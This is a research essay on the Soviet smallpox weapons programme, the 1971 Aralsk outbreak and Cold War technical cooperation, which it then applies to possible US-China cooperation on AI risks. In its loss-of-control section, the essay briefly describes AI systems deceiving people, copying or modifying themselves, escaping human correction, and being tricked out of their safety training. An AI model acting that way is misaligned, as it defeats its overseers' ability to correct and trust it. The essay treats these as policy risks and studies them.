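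The documents that would show what the Soviet leadership decided remain classified, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who worked in the programme. The best known is Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992 and then moved to the United States. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) claims that the military kept smallpox in underground bunkers at its plants. Alibek also told the CIA that the Soviet Union had stockpiled several tons of the virus, according to *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Arms Control Association).

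Alibek was well placed to know about the programme in the late 1980s, but he could have learned about the 1960s only from others. The book was also meant to warn Americans that their defences were inadequate, which was a reason to stress the danger.

The fullest account is the 2012 history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls encyclopedic. They interviewed many former Biopreparat scientists and compared their accounts, so the book is more reliable than any one memoir. But Zilinskas concedes that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about decisions at the top. Jonathan Tucker's history of smallpox, *Scourge* (2001), was published before the main document on the Aralsk outbreak became public.

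In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued for some 20 years in breach of the Convention. His admission is strong evidence because it embarrassed his own government, but it concerned the programme as a whole. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials returned to saying that the work had been purely defensive.

Even Henderson, who had more reason than most to think well of the Soviets, accepted that they had tried to make smallpox into a weapon. The attempt is about as well established as it could be without the archives. It is much less certain how large the stockpile was and whether Soviet leaders ever seriously planned to use it.

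### The outbreak at Aralsk

In September 1971 doctors in Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, realised that smallpox was spreading there. Ten people caught it, and three of them, a young teacher and two babies, died. Officials halted almost all transport in and out, isolated hundreds of people and vaccinated nearly the whole population in less than two weeks, which ended the outbreak. International rules required the Soviet government to report it to the WHO, but the government did not. The WHO's official history lists no smallpox in the Soviet Union after 1961.

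The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist who had just toured the Aral Sea on a research ship. The Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the same sea. The official Soviet report, which Tucker and Zilinskas published in translation, suggested that she had caught smallpox at one of the ship's stops. In an analysis published with it, Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argued that a weapons test had infected her.

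Some of Zelicoff's best evidence came from a telephone interview in 2002, in which the woman said she had never gone ashore because only the men were allowed to leave the ship. According to the official report, she visited three ports, bought a towel, some fabric and a dress, and fell ill on 6 August. Smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to cause symptoms, so if that date is right, she would have caught it before the ship reached the first of those ports, on 29 July.

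She remembered falling ill on 11 or 12 August, which fits better with her brother's illness about two weeks later. If so, she caught smallpox around 30 July, when the ship was probably near the island. But the ship was also in port on 29 and 31 July, so the dates fit infection in port almost as well. Zelicoff's argument therefore depends heavily on her memory, 31 years later, that she stayed on board.

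It also depends on Pyotr Burgasov, a general who had been the Soviet Union's chief sanitary physician. RFE/RL reported that in late 2001 Burgasov told the newspaper Moscow News that a smallpox test had caused the deaths in Aralsk and that the ship had sailed too close to the island. He said that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered that nobody say another word about it.

Burgasov is a poor witness. He wrongly said that everyone infected had died, and he had earlier blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, when the cause was an accident at a military plant. But unlike the meat story, which protected the weapons programme, his account of Aralsk incriminated it.

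In one of the commentaries that Tucker and Zilinskas published, Jack Woodall, an infectious disease specialist, wrote that the evidence was too weak to tell whether the outbreak came from a test or a natural source. Afghanistan had reported 482 smallpox cases in the first eight months of 1971, and the disease had reached Mashhad, in north-eastern Iran, the previous October. Travellers could have carried it along the trade routes to the Aral Sea. Woodall also doubted that virus from the island could have reached the ship. Zelicoff thought the official silence was suspicious, but Woodall pointed out that the Soviet Union often failed to report epidemics.

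Bakyt Atshabar, the Kazakh scientist who gave Tucker and Zilinskas the report, thought the Afghan route less plausible because doctors along the way would certainly have noticed cases. This argument is not very convincing, since doctors in Aralsk took about six weeks to recognise smallpox in their own town.

In June 2002 Henderson also said that the outbreak could have come from Afghanistan, according to the Herald-Standard's *Research suggests smallpox killed three in Russia*. In a later commentary, he accepted that a test could have been the source and treated the outbreak as further evidence of Soviet weapons work. But he firmly rejected Zelicoff's suggestion that the Soviets had an unusually deadly strain that might resist the vaccine. He argued that ten cases were too few to show this, and that people vaccinated in childhood had lost much of their protection. Two other commentators,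 Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover, added that vaccination had helped to stop the outbreak.

A weapons test is the more likely source, because the woman's account and Burgasov's both point to it. The two accounts may not be fully independent, since Zelicoff interviewed her six months after the Moscow News article. Zilinskas has since stated the test as a fact, but the 2016 paper contradicts the Soviet report by dating the outbreak to 1972 and counting five deaths. If tissue from the victims survives, scientists could settle the question by comparing the virus in it with samples from Afghanistan.

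### Did the weapons programme use the campaign?

Even if the outbreak was natural, some of the WHO's Soviet partners very probably knew that their government was hiding it. According to the official report, a laboratory in Moscow tested patients' blood, and Zelicoff thinks this was probably the institute that diagnosed specimens for the WHO. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist who wrote another of the commentaries, says that the institute's Nelja Maltseva, one of the campaign's vaccine advisers, took part in the investigation. Scientists in her position could hardly have told the WHO about the outbreak without serious risk to themselves, and they may have known nothing about weapons.

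The weapons programme and the health ministry overlapped at the top. Yefim Smirnov, the general who directed the weapons work for most of the period from the 1950s to 1985, had been health minister from 1947 to 1952. Burgasov had helped run Soviet defences against biological attack before becoming a senior health official. According to Zilinskas, the health ministry had its own research units connected with biological weapons, though almost nothing is known about what they did before 1970. None of this shows that Venediktov, the deputy minister who promised Henderson "full support", knew about the smallpox work.

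The overlap is also a reason to be cautious about Soviet statistics. Burgasov very probably wrote the 1968 publication from which the WHO's official history took its count of Soviet smallpox cases in the 1950s. Nothing suggests that the count is false, but Burgasov was willing to mislead foreigners about disease when the military had something to hide.

The allegation against Zhdanov, who had proposed eradication in 1958, is fairly credible but concerns a period after he left the health ministry in 1961. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet government set up a council on molecular biology and genetics in 1972 that included the defence and health ministries. Zhdanov chaired the council by 1973, according to the Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*. The council's deputy head, Igor Domaradskij, later wrote a memoir that gave it a central place in the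 weapons programme. The Capital Research Center is an advocacy group with a political case to make, but Domaradskij worked directly under Zhdanov and had good reason to know.

Zhdanov therefore probably helped to guide weapons research in the 1970s, but this does not show that the 1958 proposal was a military trick. To plan one, the military would have had to expect, about 20 years in advance, that eradication would succeed, which many experts thought impossible. It would also have had to accept that Soviet citizens would lose their protection along with everyone else.

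It is harder to say whether virus from the campaign reached the military. It could have, because the WHO was flying specimens to Moscow and Soviet doctors were working in India. No published record seems to trace a WHO specimen to a weapons laboratory, though a common allegation is that the military's virus came from India. The military did not need a WHO specimen, because it could have taken virus from imported cases, including those in Moscow in 1959–60. The weapons work had probably begun before the WHO started sending specimens to Moscow.

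### The American halt and a treaty without inspectors

The United States started its own biological weapons programme in 1943. Before 1969 it did much the same kind of research as the Soviet Union, according to Leitenberg's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). The United States is not known to have stockpiled smallpox as a weapon. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme on 25 November 1969, and the government destroyed its stocks between 1970 and 1972 while American and foreign journalists watched.

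The Soviet Union decided to expand its programme at about the same time. According to Domaradskij, the programme had been so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. Zilinskas attributes its revival largely to Smirnov and to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who persuaded the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. Ovchinnikov apparently cared more about rescuing Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West, than about weapons. He reportedly said that if you "offer one weapon" then "you'll get full support".

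Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could also appeal to fear of the United States. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on biological weapons.

American intelligence may have made this worse. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that it spread false stories of a continuing American programme after 1969, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Their evidence mainly concerns anthrax, so it does little to explain why the smallpox work continued.

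The Convention provided no inspectors or other means of checking compliance, and a government that suspected another of cheating could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found no firm evidence in them of an offensive Soviet programme. Washington apparently first heard about the smallpox work in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Even after the programme came to light, other governments imposed no sanctions on Moscow.

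Inspections in the United States would probably have changed little, because Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence already knew that the Americans had stopped. Inspections in the Soviet Union might have exposed the programme, but Moscow might have refused to sign a treaty that required them. Governments negotiated over an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

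### Why eradication made a hidden stock more dangerous

A smallpox weapon could do only limited harm to a country that vaccinated its people, but more with each year after vaccination stopped. The United States gave up routine vaccination in 1972, the year it signed the Convention, and other countries followed as the disease disappeared. The campaign's success therefore increased what a government could gain from secretly keeping the virus. The Soviet Union was also at risk, because smallpox could have spread back to its own people once they too were unprotected.

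The WHO's checks did not cover this danger, because its commissions looked for people with smallpox, not stored virus. The WHO had to rely on governments to declare what their laboratories held. Asking to send a commission to Zagorsk would have been very different from asking to see villages and hospital records, and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused.

The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination 17 years before it learned of the Soviet programme. Continuing to vaccinate at the 1968 rate over those years would have cost about $2.5 billion, and about 150 people would have died from complications. No attack came, so in hindsight stopping was clearly right. It might have been right even if the government had known about the programme, because storing vaccine for an emergency costs far less than vaccinating everyone.

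After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the United States stockpiled enough smallpox vaccine for every American. It also began vaccinating a small number of medical workers, as Dawn reported. The Soviet programme was only one reason for this, but it meant that part of the money saved by eradication was spent on protection against smallpox.

Eradicating smallpox was worthwhile even with a partner that cheated. The Soviet military started its smallpox work while the disease was still killing large numbers of people every year, so abandoning the campaign would have left the world with both the disease and the weapon. The WHO's checks on vaccine and on the last cases also proved reliable. The main thing nobody inspected was laboratories, and the Soviet Union deceived its partners about its work there for decades. Rivals can evidently cooperate without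 checking everything, but the smallpox case gives them no reason to expect honesty about what they don't check.

### The stocks that remain

After eradication, laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox virus or handed it over, until only two authorised stocks remained. One is at the CDC in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved it to Vector, a Siberian institute that had belonged to Biopreparat. Alibek claims that Vector tested a smallpox weapon in 1990, so the official Russian stock went to an institute that had probably worked on smallpox weapons.

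Other stocks may exist. According to the Arms Control Association, the CIA obtained circumstantial evidence of undeclared virus in several countries. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain* reports that in 2002 the CIA was following up an informant's claim that a Russian researcher had given Iraq a strain in 1990. No such stock turned up in Iraq after the American invasion of 2003.

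In the 1990s the World Health Assembly set dates for destroying the two authorised stocks, then postponed them. Sandakhchiev, who directed Vector, wrote that supporters of destruction saw it partly as a way to build confidence between the superpowers. He objected that destroying civilian stocks would not resolve remaining questions about secret military work. He was right, although he had an obvious interest in keeping his institute's collection and drawing attention away from its past.

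Scientists also disagreed about whether the virus was still useful for research. The virologist Wolfgang Joklik argued for keeping it in *The Remaining Smallpox Virus Stocks Are Too Valuable To Be Destroyed*. *From Russia without love* quotes an opposing view that its research value was "pure wishful thinking". Both stocks still existed in 2022, when Gronvall and Sell again called for their destruction in *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and was spreading false rumours about secret biological weapons laboratories there.

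The possibility of hidden stocks is a reason to keep some virus, so that scientists can test new drugs and vaccines against it. It is also a reason to destroy the two authorised stocks, because any government later found with the virus would then have no excuse. Destroying them would also prevent those stocks from causing another laboratory accident like the one in Birmingham in 1978. But governments would still have to rely on each other's word that no virus remains.

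## Did other Soviet–American technical cooperation work the same way?

The smallpox campaign combined a shared danger, contributions each side could make separately, the WHO as a go-between, and work that seemed to give away few military secrets. One case is not enough to tell which of these mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on a polio vaccine, on locks for nuclear weapons and on measuring nuclear tests. Each project lacked something the smallpox campaign had, yet each achieved at least part of its aim.

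### The polio vaccine

Unlike smallpox, polio was still causing epidemics in both countries in the 1950s. The United States licensed Jonas Salk's killed-virus vaccine in 1955. Albert Sabin of the University of Cincinnati was developing an oral rival made from live, weakened virus. By the time it was ready for large trials, so many Americans had received Salk's vaccine that Sabin had too few people to test his on at home, according to Distillations' *Political Ills* (2016).

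In January 1956 Mikhail Chumakov, who headed a new polio institute in Moscow, toured American laboratories with two colleagues. The US government let them travel only by train. Chumakov invited Sabin to Moscow, and Sabin went that June, after the FBI had questioned him twice. Sabin then asked the State Department for permission to send the Soviets samples of his weakened polio virus. The Defense Department warned that the samples could be turned into biological weapons, but the State Department approved the shipment. Although the warning was not absurd, given that the Soviet military later made smallpox into a weapon, the weakened virus added little to the risk because the Soviet Union already had plenty of dangerous polio virus from its own epidemics.

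Chumakov tested the vaccine on 20,000 children in 1958. Hotez writes that Chumakov then got round an obstructive health minister by appealing directly to the Kremlin. *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (1961), by Chumakov and his colleagues, reports that 15.2 million people were vaccinated in 1959 and about 77.5 million in 1960, compared with some 1.3 million children in the American trial of Salk's vaccine. Vargha's *Between East and West* (2014) cites the same report but puts the Soviet trial at over 16.5 million people, which is close to the report's figure for 1959 alone.

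The Soviets used no placebos or control groups of the kind in Salk's trial, and many American scientists distrusted the results. The WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann of Yale University to check them. Distillations describes her report as noncommittal, while Hotez says that a WHO representative confirmed that the trials were safe and the vaccine worked. Hotez was writing to promote vaccine diplomacy, so the Distillations account may be closer to the truth. At a conference in Washington, Americans criticised the Soviet work so harshly that a Soviet deputy health minister interrupted to say that "we in the Soviet Union love our children".

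The vaccine worked, and countries on both sides came to use it. But Vargha finds that the two sides cooperated on developing the vaccine and not on its adoption, which followed Cold War lines. Hungary imported Salk's vaccine from the West in 1957 and got Sabin's from the Soviet Union two years later. The two sides also competed for credit. *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (Smirnova, 2023) describes how Soviet officials and media sometimes "forgot" the vaccine's American origin and called the organisers of the Soviet trials its developers. The WHO had only reviewed the work, so it could not take the credit as it later did for smallpox.

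The WHO did more in research on viruses that ticks and mosquitoes carry. According to *Arbovirology and Cold War Collaborations*, the WHO had helped turn exchanges between pairs of countries into a joint programme by the early 1960s. Its 1960 study group was mostly Western, but had a member from Moscow and a vice-chairman from Bratislava.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries would be safer if no Soviet officer could start a war alone. Early PALs were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

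The United States did not have to trust Moscow to make this offer, because it would lose almost nothing if the Soviets ignored the designs. But sharing the designs does not show that the Soviets fitted them to their weapons, so the case is hard to count as a success.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined PALs in a 2024 study of when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed to. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises the two conditions that Ding emphasises:

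- **Technological complexity.** One government can explain a simple device to another, but a complex one requires experts from both sides to work closely together.
- **Mutual trust.** Close work may expose sensitive information on either side, so the more complex the technology is, the more the two governments must trust each other.

By this reasoning, the United States could describe the principle of a lock to a country it distrusted, but would hesitate to share safety features built deep into a warhead.

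In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed their official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts still hold unofficial talks, most recently in July 2026. Loss of trust is a likelier cause of the breakdown than technical complexity, since nuclear security can hardly have become too complex to discuss in ten years.

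### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not approve it for another 16 years. For most of the 1980s the American government accused the Soviets of "likely" violations.

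The dispute was about how to measure an explosion from abroad. American monitors estimated its size from seismic waves, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens these waves, but the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so the formula overestimated the size of Soviet tests. It had already put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the United States corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested, and this error produced the accusations.

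American officials also described seismic estimates as accurate only to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But monitors could reduce this error by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an error factor of K, their combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5.

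President Reagan preferred an American method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The administration said this gave the bomb's yield to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would do about as well.

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the methods together, according to a Reagan Library statement (1988). In this Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from both countries measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and quoted an American as saying,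 "we have never seen Soviet yields before". The Americans also brought home their first rock samples from the Soviet site.

The governments shared more with each other than with the public. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five earlier tests and allowed it to publish them, but the US government refused to release them or the yield of the Semipalatinsk test, so independent seismologists could not use the figures to check the American accusations.

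In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Soviet seismic stations put it at 140 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS said that the Americans' preferred method had shown them violating the treaty. The highest CORRTEX reading was only about 16% above the Soviet figure, well within the error claimed for CORRTEX, so the result did not prove a violation, but it did show how easily a legal test could appear to exceed the limit.

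The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making this possible. Van der Vink and Paine are much less impressed, arguing that seismic methods were already good enough and that the American government promoted CORRTEX to put off a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, because it required a hole drilled beside the bomb in advance. A Pentagon official who left the administration in 1988 wrote that some colleagues regarded such limitations as virtues.

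Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group, so both probably had a stake in the argument. Still, the official's account is good evidence that some people in Washington wanted delay, though not that a full ban would otherwise have come sooner. On the Soviet side, a foreign ministry official said that Moscow went along partly to avoid offending the Americans while it sought cuts in other weapons. The experiment probably did remove the obstacle to ratification, but the American government had created much of that obstacle.

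The experiment fits Ding's conditions poorly. Weapons scientists had to work together at each other's most secret sites while one government was accusing the other of cheating. Participants later said they came to trust each other through the work, so trust may have been as much a result of the cooperation as a condition for it. The governments also reduced the need for trust by having both sides measure both explosions.

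RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes instead from the PALs that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The test measurements are a better example of this. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories first worked together on those measurements, about 25 years after the United States had shared the PAL designs. Both American and Russian participants trace the laboratories' later cooperation to that work.

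### Comparing the cases

Three other efforts failed. Both superpowers contributed to the unsuccessful campaign to eradicate malaria, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. In the third case, now almost forgotten, the United States proposed in 1979 to put an American seismic station at Obninsk, in Russia, to help monitor a future test ban. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then the United States had restricted technology exports over the invasion of Afghanistan and decided it could not supply the equipment.

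| Case | Common threat | Military sensitivity | Separable contributions | Third-party broker | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–80 | Imported disease | Low for vaccine, high for virus | Yes | WHO | Vaccine tests and commissions | Disease eradicated |
| Polio vaccine, 1956–60 | Epidemics at home | Low, despite a warning | Mostly | WHO, as reviewer only | Limited | Vaccine widely used |
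| PALs, early 1960s | Unauthorised launch | High, but the basic design revealed little | Yes, a one-way gift | None | None | Designs shared; effect unclear |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1987–90 | Undetected cheating | High | No | None | The purpose of the project | Treaty ratified |
| Malaria eradication, from 1955 | Disease, mostly abroad | Low | Yes | WHO | Searches for remaining cases | Eradication failed |
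| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1972 | Biological attack | High | Yes, each side disarmed alone | None | None | Soviet Union cheated |
| Obninsk seismic station, 1979–80 | Undetected tests | Equipment under export controls | No | None | The purpose of the project | Abandoned |

In all four successes, each side could give what the project needed without revealing much else. A vaccine strain revealed nothing about American defences, and a cable beside a bomb measured its power without exposing its design. Every case involved a common threat, including the failures, so a common threat was not enough for success. Low military sensitivity was not essential, since two of the successes concerned nuclear weapons.

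Only the disease projects used a broker. Smallpox eradication needed one partly because it depended on dozens of other governments, while the nuclear projects involved only two. In most of the successes, it helped that each country could do its part separately, but the test measurements succeeded without this. Good relations were not essential, since the United States shared permissive action links (PALs) in the years of the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. The other projects did benefit from improved relations, with the polio work following Stalin's death and the test measurements following Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power.

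How much a government needed verification seems to have depended on what it would lose if the other side deceived it. It would have lost very little by being deceived about PALs, but a great deal by being deceived about a treaty that limited its own weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention imposed such limits without any verification, and it failed. This pattern makes sense, but it is based on seven cases, and the explanation was made after the fact.

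Cooperation also did not guarantee success. The malaria campaign shared most of these features with smallpox eradication but failed, mainly because of the disease itself.

### The successes people remember

Smallpox is the only success among seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, so a reader who knew only that story would badly overestimate the chance of eradicating a disease. The history of cooperation between rivals has the same problem, because writers choose examples in which something happened. A proposal that was never carried out, like the station at Obninsk, leaves them little to write about.

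Hotez's history of vaccine diplomacy presents cooperation on polio and smallpox as a success and leaves out the failed malaria campaign. Bucknall and colleagues took their historical examples from earlier writing on AI safety cooperation, so the same few cases probably pass from one paper to the next. They use these cases to explain why rivals sometimes cooperate. The cases are adequate for that, but not for estimating how often attempts at cooperation succeed.

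Some AI governance researchers have recognised the problem. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Toby Ord warns that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. In another, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warn against generalising from a single case and point out that the historical record may be biased. Hatz still defends such comparisons, partly because failures can also be instructive. A frequently cited failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology that the Soviet Union rejected.

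Hatz's review may have some selection bias, however, because it included only works that made recommendations for AI. It could have left out a study that found no lessons for AI in nuclear history.

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues usefully looked for a case of non-compliance under each of the five security arrangements they studied. Under the New START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, Russia stopped allowing inspections. But the study covers only arrangements that governments reached, so it provides little evidence about why other proposals never became agreements.

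A fairer test would start from a list of all the technical cooperation the two rivals proposed, including projects they refused or abandoned. Nobody seems to have compiled one. Without it, a successful case can still show that some feature, such as a broker, was unnecessary, but remembered successes, however many there are, can't show how likely the next attempt is to work.

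## Which AI risks share the features that made smallpox cooperation possible?

The smallpox case can still help in comparing AI risks. Smallpox had six features that made cooperation easier: neither superpower wanted the disease, a vaccine already existed, health workers could count cases, the vaccine had little military value, each side could contribute separately, and the work was over when cases reached zero. Of four AI risks that might concern both the United States and China, none shares all six features, but biological attack by terrorists shares the most and military competition the fewest.

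### Smallpox as an argument about AI

Nobody seems to have published a detailed case for AI cooperation based on smallpox. Hatz found that nuclear history dominates proposals for governing AI, particularly those about catastrophic risks. Smallpox comes up more often in arguments about other diseases. Brookings' *The US cooperated with the Soviets on smallpox* used the smallpox program to urge the United States and China to distribute COVID-19 vaccine together, and suggested that this could also improve their relations. It quoted Hotez's figure of 450 million Soviet smallpox vaccine doses, which is probably about a quarter of what the Soviet Union gave.

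*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to making a smallpox argument about AI. Yang objects to modelling AI diplomacy on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A few states own all the nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, whereas AI models spread to anyone who wants them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang therefore wants an early-warning system like those used for epidemics.

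The comparison describes the spread of AI well, but it leaves out why AI spreads. People adopt models because they are useful, while nobody wanted to catch smallpox. An early-warning system also helps only if somebody can respond. Health workers who found a smallpox case could respond with a vaccine.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two countries talking. That may be right, but a common threat does not guarantee that cooperation will succeed, since the malaria campaign had one too and failed.

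A rough comparison of the risks looks like this:

| Risk | Unwanted by both | Proven remedy | Countable progress | Remedy of little military value | Separable contributions | Clear end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Vaccine, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-assisted biological attack by non-state groups | Yes | Partial | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Only when others attack | Partial | Partly | No | Yes | No |
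| Loss of control over advanced AI | Yes, but they may disagree how likely it is | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Military competition in AI | Only accidents | No | No | No | A few promises | No |

### Biological attack by non-state groups

Neither the United States nor China would gain if terrorists used AI to make a pathogen. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, points out that a model that helped terrorists would be dangerous whether it came from San Francisco or Hangzhou. *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, also counts biological threats among the risks that neither country can manage alone.

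Protection against terrorists using dangerous AI models is close to a weakest-link public good. If one company releases such a model for anyone to download, safeguards at other companies do little to stop terrorists from using it.

The remedies are partial. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. Each country can do this at home, which suits rivals. But testing whether a model could help make a weapon requires knowledge of weapons. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint tests could leak this knowledge, and that a good measure of a dangerous ability could guide somebody trying to build a system that has it. The secret Soviet smallpox programme also shows that a government may want to keep a pathogen from others while developing it as a weapon itself.

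Progress would be hard to see. Every smallpox case came from an earlier one, so two years without a case were strong evidence that transmission had stopped. The same period without a biological attack would be much weaker evidence that the threat had ended, because a new group could start planning one at any time. Governments could also never stop taking precautions, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

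### Cyberattack

AI-enabled cyberattacks are only partly a shared threat. Both governments want to stop criminals from hacking their hospitals and power grids, but both also spy on foreign networks and may want to disrupt them in a war.

A software patch is like a vaccine in some respects. It costs almost nothing to copy, and its author can send it to everyone without a joint programme. But a government that discloses a flaw may lose a way into its rival's systems, while the Soviet Union lost no weapon by giving away vaccine. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a powerful tool for undermining it. Studying the danger together would also be awkward. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating the risk to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of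 it, which few governments would show to a rival.

Countries have less need to agree here, however, because each gains from patching its own systems whatever its rival does. In 1967, no country could safely stop vaccinating until every other country was free of smallpox. Governments could usefully share reports of attacks by criminals, but they would have to keep doing so indefinitely because new software introduces new flaws.

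### Loss of control

"Loss of control" is the danger that advanced AI systems act against people's intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It would threaten both the United States and China, whichever one built the system. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements showing that prominent people in both countries take this risk seriously. Scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy or modify themselves. US Representative Don Beyer said that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction.

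Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common the worry is in either government. More recent evidence has the same limit. According to China-US Focus, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Chinese experts to discuss runaway AI with two American colleagues in 2026, but people who accept such an invitation are probably more worried than most.

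The most important difference from smallpox is that the United States and China are competing for advanced AI. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up no advantage over each other by getting rid of smallpox. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. They argue that racing is dangerous because a country might lose the race, the race might cause a war, and the winner might lose control of what it built. They also think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If they are right, cooperation is easier than the slogan suggests.

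Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether this is true depends on how likely each government thinks disaster is. Suppose one country holds back and the other considers going ahead alone. Let V be the value of winning, L the loss if control fails, and q the chance that it fails. Going ahead has a positive expected value if (1 − q)V is greater than qL, or whenever q is less than V/(V + L). If losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, a government should hold back only if it puts the risk above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If losing control would be a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1%.

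Two governments could therefore agree that loss of control would be terrible and still disagree about whether to slow down. A country that holds back also needs to know that its rival is doing the same, since otherwise it might lose to the rival and still be harmed by the rival's accident. Smallpox eradication required neither this agreement nor this assurance, because the United States would have gained even if it had paid for all the foreign aid itself.

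There is also no known remedy for loss of control. Dattani (2026), in *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*, calls smallpox eradication technologically easy and financially cheap, and blames the delays on political and operational hurdles. Loss of control is a technical problem as well. Bucknall and colleagues call current methods for keeping models within bounds fragile, and users can still trick models into ignoring their safety training.

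Some safety methods also make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, makes the model both better behaved and better at tasks. A country that shared such a method might help its rival catch up, while a better smallpox vaccine could only protect people from smallpox.

### Military competition

Military competition in AI has little in common with smallpox eradication because it is mostly a contest for better weapons. Working on weapons together would also teach each side a lot about the other's forces. Rendall and colleagues add that AI cannot easily be counted like planes or missiles, which makes it hard to judge who is ahead.

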